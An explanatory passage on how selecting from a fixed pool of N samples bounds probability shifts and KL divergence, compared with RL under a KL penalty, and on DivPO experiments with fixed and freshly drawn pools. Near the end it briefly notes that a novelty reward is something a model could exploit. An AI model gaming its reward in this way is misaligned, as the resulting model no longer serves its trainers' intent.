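Selecting from a pool of N samples can raise the probability of any text by a factor of at most N. If the original model writes a text with probability p, the chance that it occurs in the pool is at most Np, and no selection rule can choose it more often than it occurs. With 100 samples, text that the model writes once in a million answers can make up at most one in 10,000 selected answers. Training with a KL penalty at β = 0.1 can multiply the odds of such text by 22,000 if its reward is 1 higher than that of other text.

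The limit also means that the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original model's answers is at most log N, or 4.6 for 100 samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved a tighter limit for the case where a fixed score picks the best answer:

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

For 100 samples this gives 3.6.

A fixed pool also prevents the feedback loop that amplifies noise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model rewarded for slightly odd text writes more of it, and the next update can favour even odder versions. In offline DivPO, the original model writes every answer before training begins.

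These limits apply to the selected answers, not to the model that learns from them. If those answers consistently contain rare words, the model may learn to use rarer words than any in the pool. The effect also compounds with each new pool, so three rounds that each multiply a probability by 100 could in principle make one-in-a-million text common. The limits protect ExpDis even less, because the novelty reward has already changed its explorer by the time it writes the answers, so ExpDis depends mainly on the filter.

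A fixed pool limits good discoveries in the same way. A solution the model finds once in 10,000 attempts appears in only about 1% of pools of 100, and training cannot favour it in the other pools. Drawing new samples during training can help. Lanchantin and colleagues had a model invent people with a name, a birthplace and a job. On average, 24% of these details were distinct before training, 45% after DivPO with a fixed pool, and 54% when DivPO drew new samples at every step. The reward model's score did not fall, although the task left little room for nonsense.

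Making the pool more varied helps more than making it larger. In the programming experiment, training on four solutions written from different plans produced a better model than training on 64 ordinary ones. The plans added variety without a novelty reward that the model could exploit, but they were limited to approaches the model could already suggest.
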